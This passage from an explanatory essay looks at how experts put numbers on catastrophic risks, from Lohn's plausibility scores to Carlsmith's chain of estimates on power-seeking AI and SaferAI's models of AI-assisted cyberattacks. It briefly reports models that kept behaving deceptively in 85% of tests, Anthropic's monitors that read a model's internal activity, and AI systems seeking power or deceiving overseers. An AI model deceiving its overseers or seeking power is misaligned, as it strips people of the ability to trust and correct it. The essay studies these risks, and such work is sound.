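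Lohn applies this to the worried and skeptical groups from the institute's follow-up study, for which he uses figures of 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could have a *C* of 0.05%, with an *N* of about 50% for the skeptics and 0.15% for the worried group. They would then agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups for these values, but asking would be easy.

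Lohn admits that this approach is also an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" and that experts have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities. The standard ways of combining experts' answers can also give different results. If two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and the rest to evidence against it, one method gives a combined Plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%.

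If nobody has studied a danger, its Plausibility is 100% because there is no evidence against it. A government that acted on Plausibility alone would face the same flood of imagined disasters that Tetlock and colleagues warned about. Lohn's questions are most useful for finding out what an expert doesn't know, and therefore what to study next.

### Makers who cannot read their own machine

In most of the earlier cases, somebody knew how the thing worked. Thiokol's engineers had designed the joint, and a reactor's owner has drawings of every pipe. An AI developer chooses the structure of a neural network, the examples it learns from and the goal of its training. A program then adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it performs well. Looking at those numbers does not reveal what the system will do in a new situation.

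Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. On December 3, 2026, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic announced that it was moving away from trying to explain these networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team will concentrate on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Lindsey adds that training meant to improve a model's character often changes its behavior only in narrow contexts.

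The usual case for asking the builders is weaker for large neural networks. A fault tree begins with a list of parts and the ways each can fail, and nobody has such a list for a large neural network. In some ways its developers are more like the gambler who watches the roulette wheel than the carpenter who made it, because they learn much of what they know about the network by testing it.

AI researchers still know more than outsiders. They can see unreleased models, training data and failed tests, and they can run experiments. Lohn cites one in which models that had behaved deceptively continued to do so 85% of the time. A statistician can work with a rate like that, but somebody who knows the systems has to design the test and judge whether the model would behave the same way outside it. Neither is an expert on how governments, armies and companies would respond, which also affects whether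 a dangerous system causes a disaster.

### Scenarios with numbers attached

One alternative to asking for a single number is to break a disaster into steps, as reactor analysts do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for AI systems that seek power. Hadshar lists his estimates up to 2070: a 65% chance that developers can affordably build systems able to plan and act strategically, an 80% chance of strong incentives to do so, a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and a 65% chance that some then seek power in ways that do great damage. Each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened, so he can multiply them:

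0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

After further steps, his estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5%. Setting out the steps lets readers see which ones they disagree with. But each number is still a judgement, and the chain covers only one route to disaster. Fouchier's chain for his laboratory was just as easy to follow, and two round guesses determined most of the answer.

Such methods work better for harms that have already happened many times. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide statistics, and security specialists know the steps an attacker has to take. In December 2025 Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published nine numerical models of AI-assisted attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model divides an attack into steps. Specialists estimate how an AI system with a given score on hacking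 tests would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the specialists' ranges to find the range of total harm.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when a scenario of rapid AI progress might arrive and what could prevent AI from matching human professionals. It also asked them questions about METR's tests that will have answers within months. If the people who expect the rapid scenario are also right about the tests, that is some evidence for their view of the pace of progress.

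Analysts can check a model of cyberattacks against the next year's attacks and correct it. They could test some early steps of an AI takeover in a laboratory, such as whether an AI system deceives its overseers, but they would have to guess how often those steps lead to the later ones.
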